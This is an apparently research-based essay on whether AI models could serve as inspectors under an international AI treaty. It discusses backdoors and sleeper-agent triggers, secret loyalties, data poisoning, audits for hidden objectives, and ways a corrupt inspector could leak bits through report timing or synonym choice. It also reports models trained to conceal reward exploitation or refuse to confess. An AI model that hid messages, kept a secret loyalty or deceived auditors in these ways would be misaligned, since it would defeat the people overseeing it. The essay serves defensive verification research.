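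A state with a secret project can also lower the hit rate. It can buy the same commercial images as its rival, run a similar detection program on its own site and keep altering the roof until the program no longer flags it. A 95% hit rate measured on ordinary data centres would then not apply to the disguised one. To get a more realistic figure, Daley proposes that teams try to defeat the detectors under conditions agreed in advance and publish the range of uncertainty, while a trusted panel keeps the most sensitive methods secret. Scientists from many countries spent two decades on comparable joint work on detecting nuclear tests before there was a comprehensive ban, and Daley thinks an AI treaty would need results far sooner.

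## AI inspectors that can report only violations

A search from outside often ends with a request to enter a building, which the host may have good reasons to refuse even if it is keeping the treaty. For example, it might also use the data centre to break codes or design missiles, and an inspector with enough access to rule out a forbidden training run could probably learn about that work too. Shulman's proposed AI inspectors would have wide access to a site but could send almost no information out of it.

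### The transparency-security trade-off

Rivals that arm against each other could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save the money, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. It has to reveal enough of a state's arming to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no amount of monitoring can do both.

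In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman describes cases in which the information that proves compliance is itself secret. If a treaty makes a state reveal where its military bases are, its rival gets a list of targets, and no method of inspection can avoid that. In other cases, inspectors pick up secrets unrelated to the treaty, possibly even from the dust on their shoes. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had members who collected intelligence, and both governments quietly accepted this.

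Vaynman's remedy for this second problem is "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what an inspector collects and confirm that the limit works. A host has only partial control over human inspectors. It can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but it cannot stop them from looking around or find out what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to control because both sides can agree on its direction and resolution.

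New technology can improve both monitoring and spying. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely, since they observe from outside and a treaty does not change what they can photograph. She expects AI to make agreements less likely because states keep their best algorithms secret, so a host could not know what its rival's AI might work out from an inspection. A detail that looks harmless could become revealing once AI combines it with thousands of others. The rival could reassure the host by explaining how its AI works, but that would give away its own technology, and even the developers of a neural network struggle to explain its outputs.

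This argument is strongest against an AI that one state owns and the other has to admit, and weaker against one that both states build from public parts and that never sends the data back to the inspecting state. Vaynman mentions a similar approach to nuclear warheads, the information barrier, which measures an object but hides the measurement. British and Norwegian scientists jointly built one that analyses gamma rays and lights a green or red lamp to show whether an object contains weapons-grade plutonium. Both sides can understand every part of such a device because it makes one physical measurement. But inspectors checking whether a research programme breaks a treaty on AI may have to read thousands of pages of code and notes, which no simple instrument can do.

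### Shulman's protocol step by step

In 2010, Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of emulated human brains from both sides. Each government could test the emulations' loyalties before an inspection by running many copies of a saved mind through staged situations, watching how they behaved and examining their software directly.

The team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. Because the program was public, both governments could check what information it let in and out. All the team's members would inspect the feeds from cameras and other sensors together. Otherwise, the host's copies could control the feeds, and the visitors would have to trust those copies' account of what was there.

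Each member of the team would have its own way to alert the outside world, so the host's copies could not suppress a report by outvoting the visitors. This would make violations harder to hide but also increase false alarms. If two inspectors each wrongly report a violation in 1% of inspections, and their errors are independent, the team will raise a false alarm in about 2% of inspections.

The team's messages would be short, which leaves little room for a hidden code. They would also be public, so the host could see exactly what its rival had learned. Finally, the program would regularly return the inspectors to a state saved before the visit, erasing their memories of it.

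An inspector that cannot remember last month's visit will not notice that a rack of chips has moved since then. To address this, the host could keep the earlier records on site and publish a hash of them, which is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. The next inspector could read the old records and use the hash to confirm that the host had not altered them.

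Much of this is easier with a language model than with an emulated brain, which nobody has yet built. An operator can run many identical copies of a model. Normal use does not change a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so the operator can reset it by clearing its working memory and any saved notes. A few lines of ordinary software can block every message except "violation" and "no violation".

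However, Shulman's reason for trusting the inspectors does not apply here, because a developer could have trained a hidden loyalty into its model. Each state could supply a model, as in Shulman's joint teams, but each host would then have to let in a model that its rival had trained.

### From structured transparency to working systems

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that Shulman's protocol tries to solve. A system has structured transparency if it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, since it can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

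Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. The first is copying, because a state that hands over its training logs cannot control what the recipient does with them. The second is bundling, which forces people to reveal extra information to prove one fact. A driving licence, for instance, shows a name and address to someone who only needs to check an age. The third is what they call the recursive oversight problem. A neutral body could look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but somebody would then have to watch that body.

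They also list five properties that a system may need. When an AI inspector examines a training run, input privacy keeps the rival state from seeing the code and logs, and output privacy keeps it from working out their contents from the verdict. Input verification establishes that the logs are genuine, and output verification establishes that the agreed model judged them. Flow governance prevents either state from changing the question unilaterally. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same approach to AI and adds that it could let small actors audit information they cannot see.

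Cryptography can provide some of these properties. For example, it lets two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing how much either has. But cryptographic methods need a precisely defined calculation, and they become extremely slow when the calculation involves running a large AI model. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model as the trusted third party instead, an arrangement they call a trusted capable model environment.

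The parties would first agree on a model, its instructions, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely, but the company does not want to reveal its code. The model reads the code and can output only "YES" or "NO". To prevent other leaks, the parties could build the model into a chip, check the chip against its blueprints with X-rays, put it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals and cut the power after each use to erase its memory.

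Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because nobody can prove that a language model will interpret a question correctly. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small 2024 model, on a puzzle about colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. When the model accepted a solution, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the correct solutions. Models are far more capable now. Having a model write a program to check the solution may also work better, since models wrote a correct program more often than they checked the solution correctly themselves.

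Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested the first working version. They ran language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that its other software cannot read. The hardware can sign a statement of which model it ran and on which data, a process called attestation. Duddu and He gave the models documents containing secrets and tried to extract the secrets with hostile questions.

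The protected hardware did not stop models from revealing secrets in their answers. In a test with questions about a private document, two of the three models revealed secrets in every answer to a hostile question, and the third did so in 57%. Extra training against such attacks reduced the rate to 11–18%. When a second model also checked the answers and rewrote suspicious ones, the rate fell to about 1%. One model still revealed secrets in 5% of answers when the questioner asked for them indirectly. A government would probably not accept that risk for its weapons designs, which is a good reason to allow only fixed answers.

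Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting one took another 29.4 seconds. By comparison, Duddu and He cite a cryptographic method that needs about five minutes to produce each token with a model of similar size.

Their test leaves out the attacks that would worry a government most. It assumes that everyone trusts the hardware's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, but China might not. It also excludes attacks that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or other physical behaviour. A host state could attempt these for as long as it liked, because the machine would be on its territory. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers had marked the secrets in advance.

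Scher and Thiergart suggest a version for treaties, an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would build together to test each other's models in a data centre they both trust. In 2024 they estimated that AI systems able to work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy, and that it would need to resist manipulation much better than models did then.

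### A worked inspection

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP. A state declares that it used 5,000 chips for 60 days to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The declared run is 10% below the limit. But if each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the 5,000 chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 60 days at full speed. The declared run accounts for only 35% of that. Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, so the figure is plausible, but the chips could also have done other, undeclared work.

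Suppose power meters suggest that the chips performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the state declared. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a gap can be innocent, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. In one of their examples, this raises the total from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Here, recalculation would add about two operations per parameter per token, enough to explain the whole gap. The other explanation is an undeclared second run of 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit that MIRI proposes.

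A power meter cannot distinguish between the two, but an inspector can by reading the training code, which shows whether the chips discarded and recalculated their results. The code is also one of the host's most valuable secrets, so an AI inspector is well suited to reading it.

The states would first have to agree on the model, its instructions and the permitted answers, and decide whether repeated operations count towards the limit. If they do, the honest run has broken the treaty. An inspector cannot make up for a rule that leaves this open, however intelligent it is.

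During training, the host's computers would save the code, the logs and occasional copies of the partly trained model, and publish a hash of each file. Afterwards, the inspector would run on a sealed computer at the data centre. It would read the code to find the size of the model and check for repeated work. It would write a short program to add up the tokens in the logs, since a program is less likely than the inspector to make an arithmetic mistake. It would also look for contradictions, such as a log that shows all 5,000 chips training on a day when maintenance records show half of them switched off.

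The hashes would not reveal whether the host had invented the logs from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss repeating parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The computers there would load a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including a false one. However, Scher and Thiergart call building a data centre that two rivals both trust "a tall order".

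The inspector would then give one of three answers: "within the limit", "over the limit" or "cannot tell". Without the third answer, it would have to guess when records were missing. A cheating host might try to get "cannot tell" every time, so the treaty should allow human inspectors to visit if that answer keeps recurring.

Both states need a copy of the inspector's model to examine it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy can also practise deceiving it. A host could keep rewriting the comments in its code until its copy of the inspector answered "within the limit". *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends making the infrastructure transparent but keeping the content of tests secret. Here, the states could publish how the inspector works but choose which stretches of training to repeat only after the host had handed over its records.

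### How much can a one-word report reveal?

A yes-or-no report carries at most one bit of information, so an inspector that sends one a week can reveal at most 52 bits a year. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A rival would need about 300 billion years to copy it through these reports. Restricted reporting therefore protects large secrets such as models, source code and training data very well.

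A corrupt inspector could still leak small secrets by using "violation" for 1 and "no violation" for 0. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres, so 24 bits are enough to identify any one square kilometre. An inspector that had learned the location of a command bunker could send it out in less than six months of weekly reports. A random eight-character password contains about 52.6 bits, so a year of reports could reveal nearly all of it.

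The host would probably notice such a code, since about half the reports would be false accusations. If the states tolerated an alarm in only one report in a hundred, the reports could carry no more than about four bits a year on average. But sometimes one bit is enough, since a single false alarm could be a prearranged signal that the host's new missile had failed its tests.

An honest inspector can also reveal too much if the rival chooses the questions. Suppose the rival could pick a new limit each week and ask whether the training run exceeded it. Each answer could halve the range of possible sizes, so after ten weeks the rival would know the run's size to within about a thousandth of the original range. The states should therefore fix the questions in the treaty and limit how often an inspector answers them.

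A report can carry information in its timing and wording as well as in its verdict. A week has 604,800 seconds, so if the inspector can choose when in the week to send its report, the timing can carry another 19 bits. If a written explanation has 50 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choice of synonyms can carry 50 hidden bits without making the text look odd.

| Form of the weekly report | Most bits per report | Most bits per year |
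|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at a fixed time | 1 | 52 |
| "Within the limit", "over the limit" or "cannot tell" | 1.6 | 82 |
| Yes or no, with a confidence from 0 to 100% | 7.7 | 398 |
| Yes or no, at any second of the week | 20.2 | 1,050 |
| Yes or no, with 50 choices between synonyms | 51 | 2,652 |

Even the last of these would take billions of years to copy a large model, but it could leak ten 256-bit encryption keys in a year. A rival that had already stolen the host's encrypted model file would need only one key to decrypt it.

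Most of these leaks are easy to close. A separate device with no AI in it could hold each verdict and publish it at noon every Monday. It would have to publish "no violation" as well, because otherwise the inspector could use silence as a signal. Duddu and He found a related leak in their own system. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so an observer can estimate the length of a hidden answer from how long the model takes. To prevent this, they made the model generate the same number of tokens every time and then removed the padding.

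Information can also leak to the host, which may learn what the other state suspects, and perhaps who informed that state, by seeing which files the inspector opens. Duddu and He measured this kind of leak in a system that searches a private database. When the model opened only the most relevant records, an observer could identify a record the model was looking for 63% of the time. Making the model read every record in a fixed order cut the figure to 5%. But this is slow, and they consider it impractical for more than about 100,000 records. The logs of one large training run could easily exceed that.

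The computer should never leave the site, since its memory could hold far more than any report. The host could destroy the computer after the inspection while the visiting state watched.

#### After an alarm

If an AI inspector can report only that a violation occurred, the accused state can't respond to the evidence and its accuser can't show it to other governments, so somebody has to examine it. Scher and Thiergart discuss this problem for a similar system, a filter that checks how people use an AI model and may send a foreign government only "permitted" or "not permitted". They suggest that a multinational committee could examine the cases marked "not permitted" on computers with no outside connection, but they admit that this may be hard to do without exposing sensitive information.

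How much a host reveals therefore depends on how often the inspector raises a false alarm. If inspectors report weekly from 50 sites and 1% of their reports are false alarms, the committee will have to look into 26 innocent cases a year. Each time, people will see the secrets that the AI inspector was supposed to keep from them. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, this would happen about once every four years.

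### Comparison with human inspectors and hardware

Human inspectors can do things at a site that a model on a sealed computer cannot, such as walking behind a wall, opening a cabinet or noticing that a supposedly empty hall is warm. They can also explain their conclusions and answer questions about them. But they remember what they see, and few people have the expertise to judge training code. Those who do probably work for a company or government that would like to know how a rival trains its models.

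Inspectors can check some things from the hardware, without reading the code. To train a large model, thousands of chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, but a finished model can run efficiently on a much smaller group. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. One full set of changes to a trillion-parameter model is about 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Sending it takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed inside a data centre, but would take 185 days at the proposed speed of one megabit per second between groups.

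Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without learning what the chips were doing. Developers can compress the data they send, which would shorten the delay. A cheating host might also add a hidden radio link, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage. If the treaty only needs to establish that a data centre is not training a large model, slow cables seem a better solution than an AI inspector, because two rivals can understand them far more easily than they can a language model.

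*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, none of which is an AI inspector. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If fully developed, each could verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

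Of the three technical methods, chip features could give the most detailed view, but the states would have to trust the supplier and might need to replace older chips. Engineers could add power sensors and data-copying devices to chips already in use. However, states could hide small projects within the sensors' margin of error, and the strongest copying devices would require new hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though their effectiveness is uncertain.

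*Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that states could not have verified rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a shared data centre to analyse the results privately. The conclusion holds even if developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly and the treaty has to cover secret military uses of AI.

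*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the company's pilot system, which copies network data from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats parts of the computation to check it. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack similar devices on H100 servers, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. These tests involve racks of chips, but a treaty would have to cover data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

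#### What an AI inspector would add

An AI inspector would still need this equipment to show that the logs were genuine and that no chips were missing from them. Sensors can measure how much computing a project did, but telling whether the project was testing a forbidden training method requires understanding its code, which an AI inspector could do. This ability would matter most under an agreement like MIRI's, which restricts research as well as computing power. Much of that research needs so few chips that power meters and network devices would be of little help in detecting it.

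An AI inspector could also read far more than a human team. A person reading 300 pages a day would need about nine years to get through a million pages of a site's code, logs and messages. Many copies of a model could read those pages in a day and retain none of them afterwards. The states might therefore agree to have everything examined, instead of the small sample that human inspectors could cover.

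The simplest way to protect secrets from inspectors is to keep them out of the sites being inspected. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states put AI data centres well away from military bases and from computers that do other work, so that an inspector's mistake would expose less. If a state does this, human inspectors and simple devices may be acceptable. The case for an AI inspector is strongest where separation is impossible, as in a military data centre whose chips could run approved models or train a forbidden one.

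## Whether rival states could trust the same AI inspector

Suppose two rival states agree to let an AI inspect a military data centre in one of them. The host worries that the inspector will leak secrets or make false accusations, and the other state worries that it will overlook a violation. To rely on its report, both governments have to believe four things: that the inspector is competent enough to recognise a violation, that it has no hidden loyalty to either state, that the computer is running the model they both approved, and that the records the inspector reads are real. A government that is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

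Hashes and attestation can show that the computer is running the model both states approved, and rerunning random stretches of training makes it risky to fake the training records. But these checks don't help if that model already contains a hidden loyalty.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system behave differently when a secret trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. In some training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model is trained to agree with the user instead. The finished model answers "Lima" unless the question begins with that phrase. It gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as before, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

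If the host had secretly planted a backdoor in the inspector, the trigger could be a comment in the host's training code, which the inspector has to read. The host could add the comment wherever it was breaking the treaty, and the inspector would answer "within the limit" every time.

The visiting state could also exploit a backdoor, even though it cannot add anything to the host's files. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers such as the user's location, a range of network addresses and the language of a request. An inspector with a language trigger might make false accusations only when the records were in Chinese. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden policy when the year is 2024. An inspector with a date trigger like this could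 pass every test the states ran before the treaty took effect.

A secret loyalty is more flexible than a fixed response to a trigger phrase. A model with a secret loyalty favours a particular person, company or state when the circumstances are right, and may do so in ways its makers never specified.

### Shulman's analysis of 2024

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed whether the United States and China could both trust the same model. He thought a state would find it very difficult to be sure that another country's AI had the loyalties its makers claimed. Russia and China already have this problem with Windows. Their security agencies can search it for deliberate weaknesses and may find some, but not all. In an AI system, a weakness could be hidden in the neural network as well as in the ordinary software.

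The interviewer suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and then train the model again themselves, much as programmers can compile a program from its source code and check that they get the same result. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. Even a record of every change and every team meeting might not rule out a backdoor. But such records help, because each one is another place where a cheat could make a mistake.

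Shulman expects the problem to become fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, since each state could then build its own advisers from textbook knowledge. It is hardest while one state is well ahead, because the state behind is the least able to examine the leader's model, and the leader may refuse to hand over a model that gives it bargaining power. A treaty to prevent a race to AGI would probably have to start under these conditions.

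### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable, given standard assumptions in cryptography. In their example, a bank hires a company to build a model that approves loans. The company makes the model check each application for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It can then sell customers a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that they contain a valid signature and the model approves them. The bank can test the model as often as it likes, but without the key it has no practical way to find even one application on which the model gives a different result from a model without the backdoor.

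This method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can't look inside the model. For some simpler types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The cheater uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers used to start training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that this stronger result applies only to very specific algorithms. It extends the idea to neural networks that the developer has deliberately obscured, but a state could refuse an obscured model.

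A newer proof is more encouraging for inspectors. Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned data, meaning training examples planted to teach the model a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on those examples. The attacker has to teach the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with enough labelled examples can train another model to recognise it in the same way. If the trigger is too complicated for the defender's model to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the original model either. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted being reconstructed this way.

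However, the defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor, and a state that had planted one would not provide them. The proof would be most useful after an inspector had misbehaved several times and investigators had the records. It also doesn't cover a backdoor that someone writes directly into the parameters or hides in the random numbers.

### Experiments on finding hidden objectives

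In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Its researchers trained the model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. This suggests that a state should insist on full access to an AI inspector before accepting it.

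AI can do some of this auditing. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with tools for reading the model's data and internal activity solved the same problem 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a much wider range of cases. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

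The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. On the group of models hardest to audit, its average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier cases but slightly reduced the agent's success on models with the stronger training against confession. A more capable auditor would probably do better, but a government could also put far more effort into hiding a loyalty than these researchers did.

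One of their successes suggests a test for a treaty inspector. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation. But when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions. Auditors could have an inspector write imaginary inspection records and see whether one country's sites kept appearing.

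#### Secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied the problem closest to the one a treaty would face. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme political views to commit acts such as sabotage, but only if those acts would help one particular politician. They used about 60,000 training conversations to teach the models when to do this and when to refuse. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate it, and in at most 1% of those in which the acts would have helped someone else.

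They then tried five ways of questioning the models. Auditors never found the secret loyalty when they knew only that a model might have one, even if they also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When they knew which politician the model favoured, but not what would activate the loyalty, the best method worked 17% of the time. Auditors of a treaty inspector would know whom to suspect, so the 17% figure is the better guide, though it comes from only 30 answers. None of these methods used the models' parameters, which might have revealed more.

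#### Scanners and probes

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses a model's parameters. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable.

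*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing all 13. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes the inspector answer "Within the limit" fits that description, but if the trigger is something like a site's location, there may be no trigger phrase for the scanner to find.

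Another method looks for the general subject of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which did not activate the backdoor but were clearly related to it. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. A suspicious hint like these might be enough for states choosing an inspector, since they could reject any model that produced one.

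States could also monitor an inspector while it works. A probe is a small program that detects patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a certain behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that simple probes distinguished triggered from normal behaviour in a sleeper agent with a score of over 99%, though the data used to build them did not contain the trigger. On the same scale, the polygraph's median score was 86%. But the researchers knew that this model was a sleeper agent, and Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has settled whether probes would work on a model trained to defeat them.

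### Training the inspector together

The two states could assemble the training data together, agree on every step and train the inspector in a shared data centre. Each would then have to make sure the other had not poisoned the data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up one part in 60 million of a 15-trillion-token training set.

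No team of people could read that much text, but an AI could read it all once for $1.5 million, at $0.10 per million tokens. False alarms are again the difficulty. In one test, Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had a language model rate a sample of 100. The model gave three its highest rating of concern, but only one of those was poisoned, so it wrongly flagged about 2% of the innocent conversations. The sample was tiny, but at that rate the model would wrongly flag 300 million of the 15 billion documents in the larger training set.

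Some poisoned data may not look suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of poisoning that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Defenders could not filter it out even when they knew exactly how it was made. It could also plant behaviour that a password would activate. The paper therefore recommends auditing the finished model as well as its data.

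States can at least prevent the attack that relies on random numbers. Each state would secretly choose a large random number and publish a hash of it. Once both hashes were public, the states would reveal their numbers and use the sum as the random seed for training. As long as one state chose honestly, the other could not control the seed.

Joint training also has a political drawback, because it would teach the weaker state how to build a capable model, which the leading state might have signed the treaty to prevent.

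### Rebuilding the model independently

One state could instead train the inspector alone and publish the data and code, and the other could repeat the training. If both ended up with identical model files, they would know that the published data and code had produced the model.

An exact match is difficult to achieve. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order in which a chip adds the terms. These small differences grow during training. Unless both states use the same chips and software and control the order of the calculations, they will probably end up with two similar models and no simple way to tell whether rounding or tampering caused the differences. Comparing the models' answers would not help, because two models can appear identical to anyone without the secret key, as the loan example shows.

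Even an exact match would not show that the training recipe was safe. If the published data had been poisoned, both states would produce a model with the same backdoor. The state with fewer chips might also struggle to repeat the training run, since a run that takes 60 days on 5,000 chips would take 600 days on 500.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Shulman also suggested making any backdoor harmless without having to locate it. The obvious way to try this is more training, but Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's earlier experiments. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) even cites work in which further training triggered the backdoor. More specialised methods have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, without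 knowledge of the trigger.

For some tasks, a method with a mathematical guarantee can correct a program's errors without locating them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Suppose a program gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random, and you want to add 7 and 5. You choose a random number, such as 2, and ask the program for 7 + 2 and 5 − 2. Then you ask it to add the results, 9 and 3. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this many times with new random numbers, the most common final answer will almost certainly be 12.

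The method works because any sum can be turned into other sums that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to problems whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The method might protect an inspector's arithmetic, but nobody knows how to turn the question "does this code use a forbidden training method?" into random questions whose answers can be combined to answer it.

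### One inspector for each side

If neither state can trust the other's model, each could supply its own. Both inspectors would read the same records, and the treaty would need a rule for combining their verdicts.

Suppose two inspectors make errors independently, and each catches 90% of violations and reports a violation in 1% of inspections where there is none. If a report from either is enough for an accusation, they miss a violation only when both overlook it, so they catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. The chance of a false accusation roughly doubles, to 2%. If both must report a violation, they catch only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of violations, but the chance of a false accusation falls to 0.01%.

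With three inspectors and a majority vote, the chance of catching a violation is:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

The same calculation with 1% in place of 90% gives a false accusation rate of about 0.03%. For a treaty with weekly reports from 50 sites, that is less than one false accusation a year. Letting either of two inspectors raise the alarm would produce about 52 false accusations a year.

These figures assume the inspectors are honest. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the host's inspector never reports a violation, or if the visiting state's inspector always reports one.

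| Reports needed for an accusation | Violations caught | False accusations | Violations caught if the host's inspector stays silent | False accusations if the visitor's inspector always accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 99% | 2% | 90% | 100% |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% | 0% | 1% |
| One of three | 99.9% | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 81% | 2% |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.01% |

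Shulman's one-vote rule was meant for inspectors whose loyalties the states had already tested. With untrusted models, the rule would let the visiting state produce an accusation whenever it wanted, and perhaps use the investigation to get its own people into the building. Requiring the inspectors to agree would let the host veto every accusation.

A majority vote among three inspectors limits the damage that one disloyal inspector can do. But if both states' inspectors are disloyal, their votes cancel out and the third inspector decides every case. The states would then still need one model that they both trust. A third country could supply it, but each state would have to believe that its rival had not corrupted it.

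Inspectors may also make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If half of each inspector's false alarms came from records that would mislead all three, the majority would make about 13 false accusations a year in the example above, instead of less than one. Models that the two states developed separately would probably share fewer errors, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

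### Cross-examination by a weaker model

The state that is behind may still be able to learn something from the leader's model without trusting it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a stronger model might similarly have to produce arguments and evidence that a weaker, trusted model could check. The weaker model would question the stronger one, look for contradictions and demand experiments recorded on video. If the rules were good enough, a dishonest model would fail however clever it was.

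Shulman mentioned an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in programs. The researchers tested ways to get useful code from it without letting the backdoors through, including having the weaker GPT-3.5 check the code. The methods helped but were not perfect.

In 2024, researchers led by Akbir Khan tested whether a weak judge can reach the truth by listening to stronger models argue. Two models that had read a story defended different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

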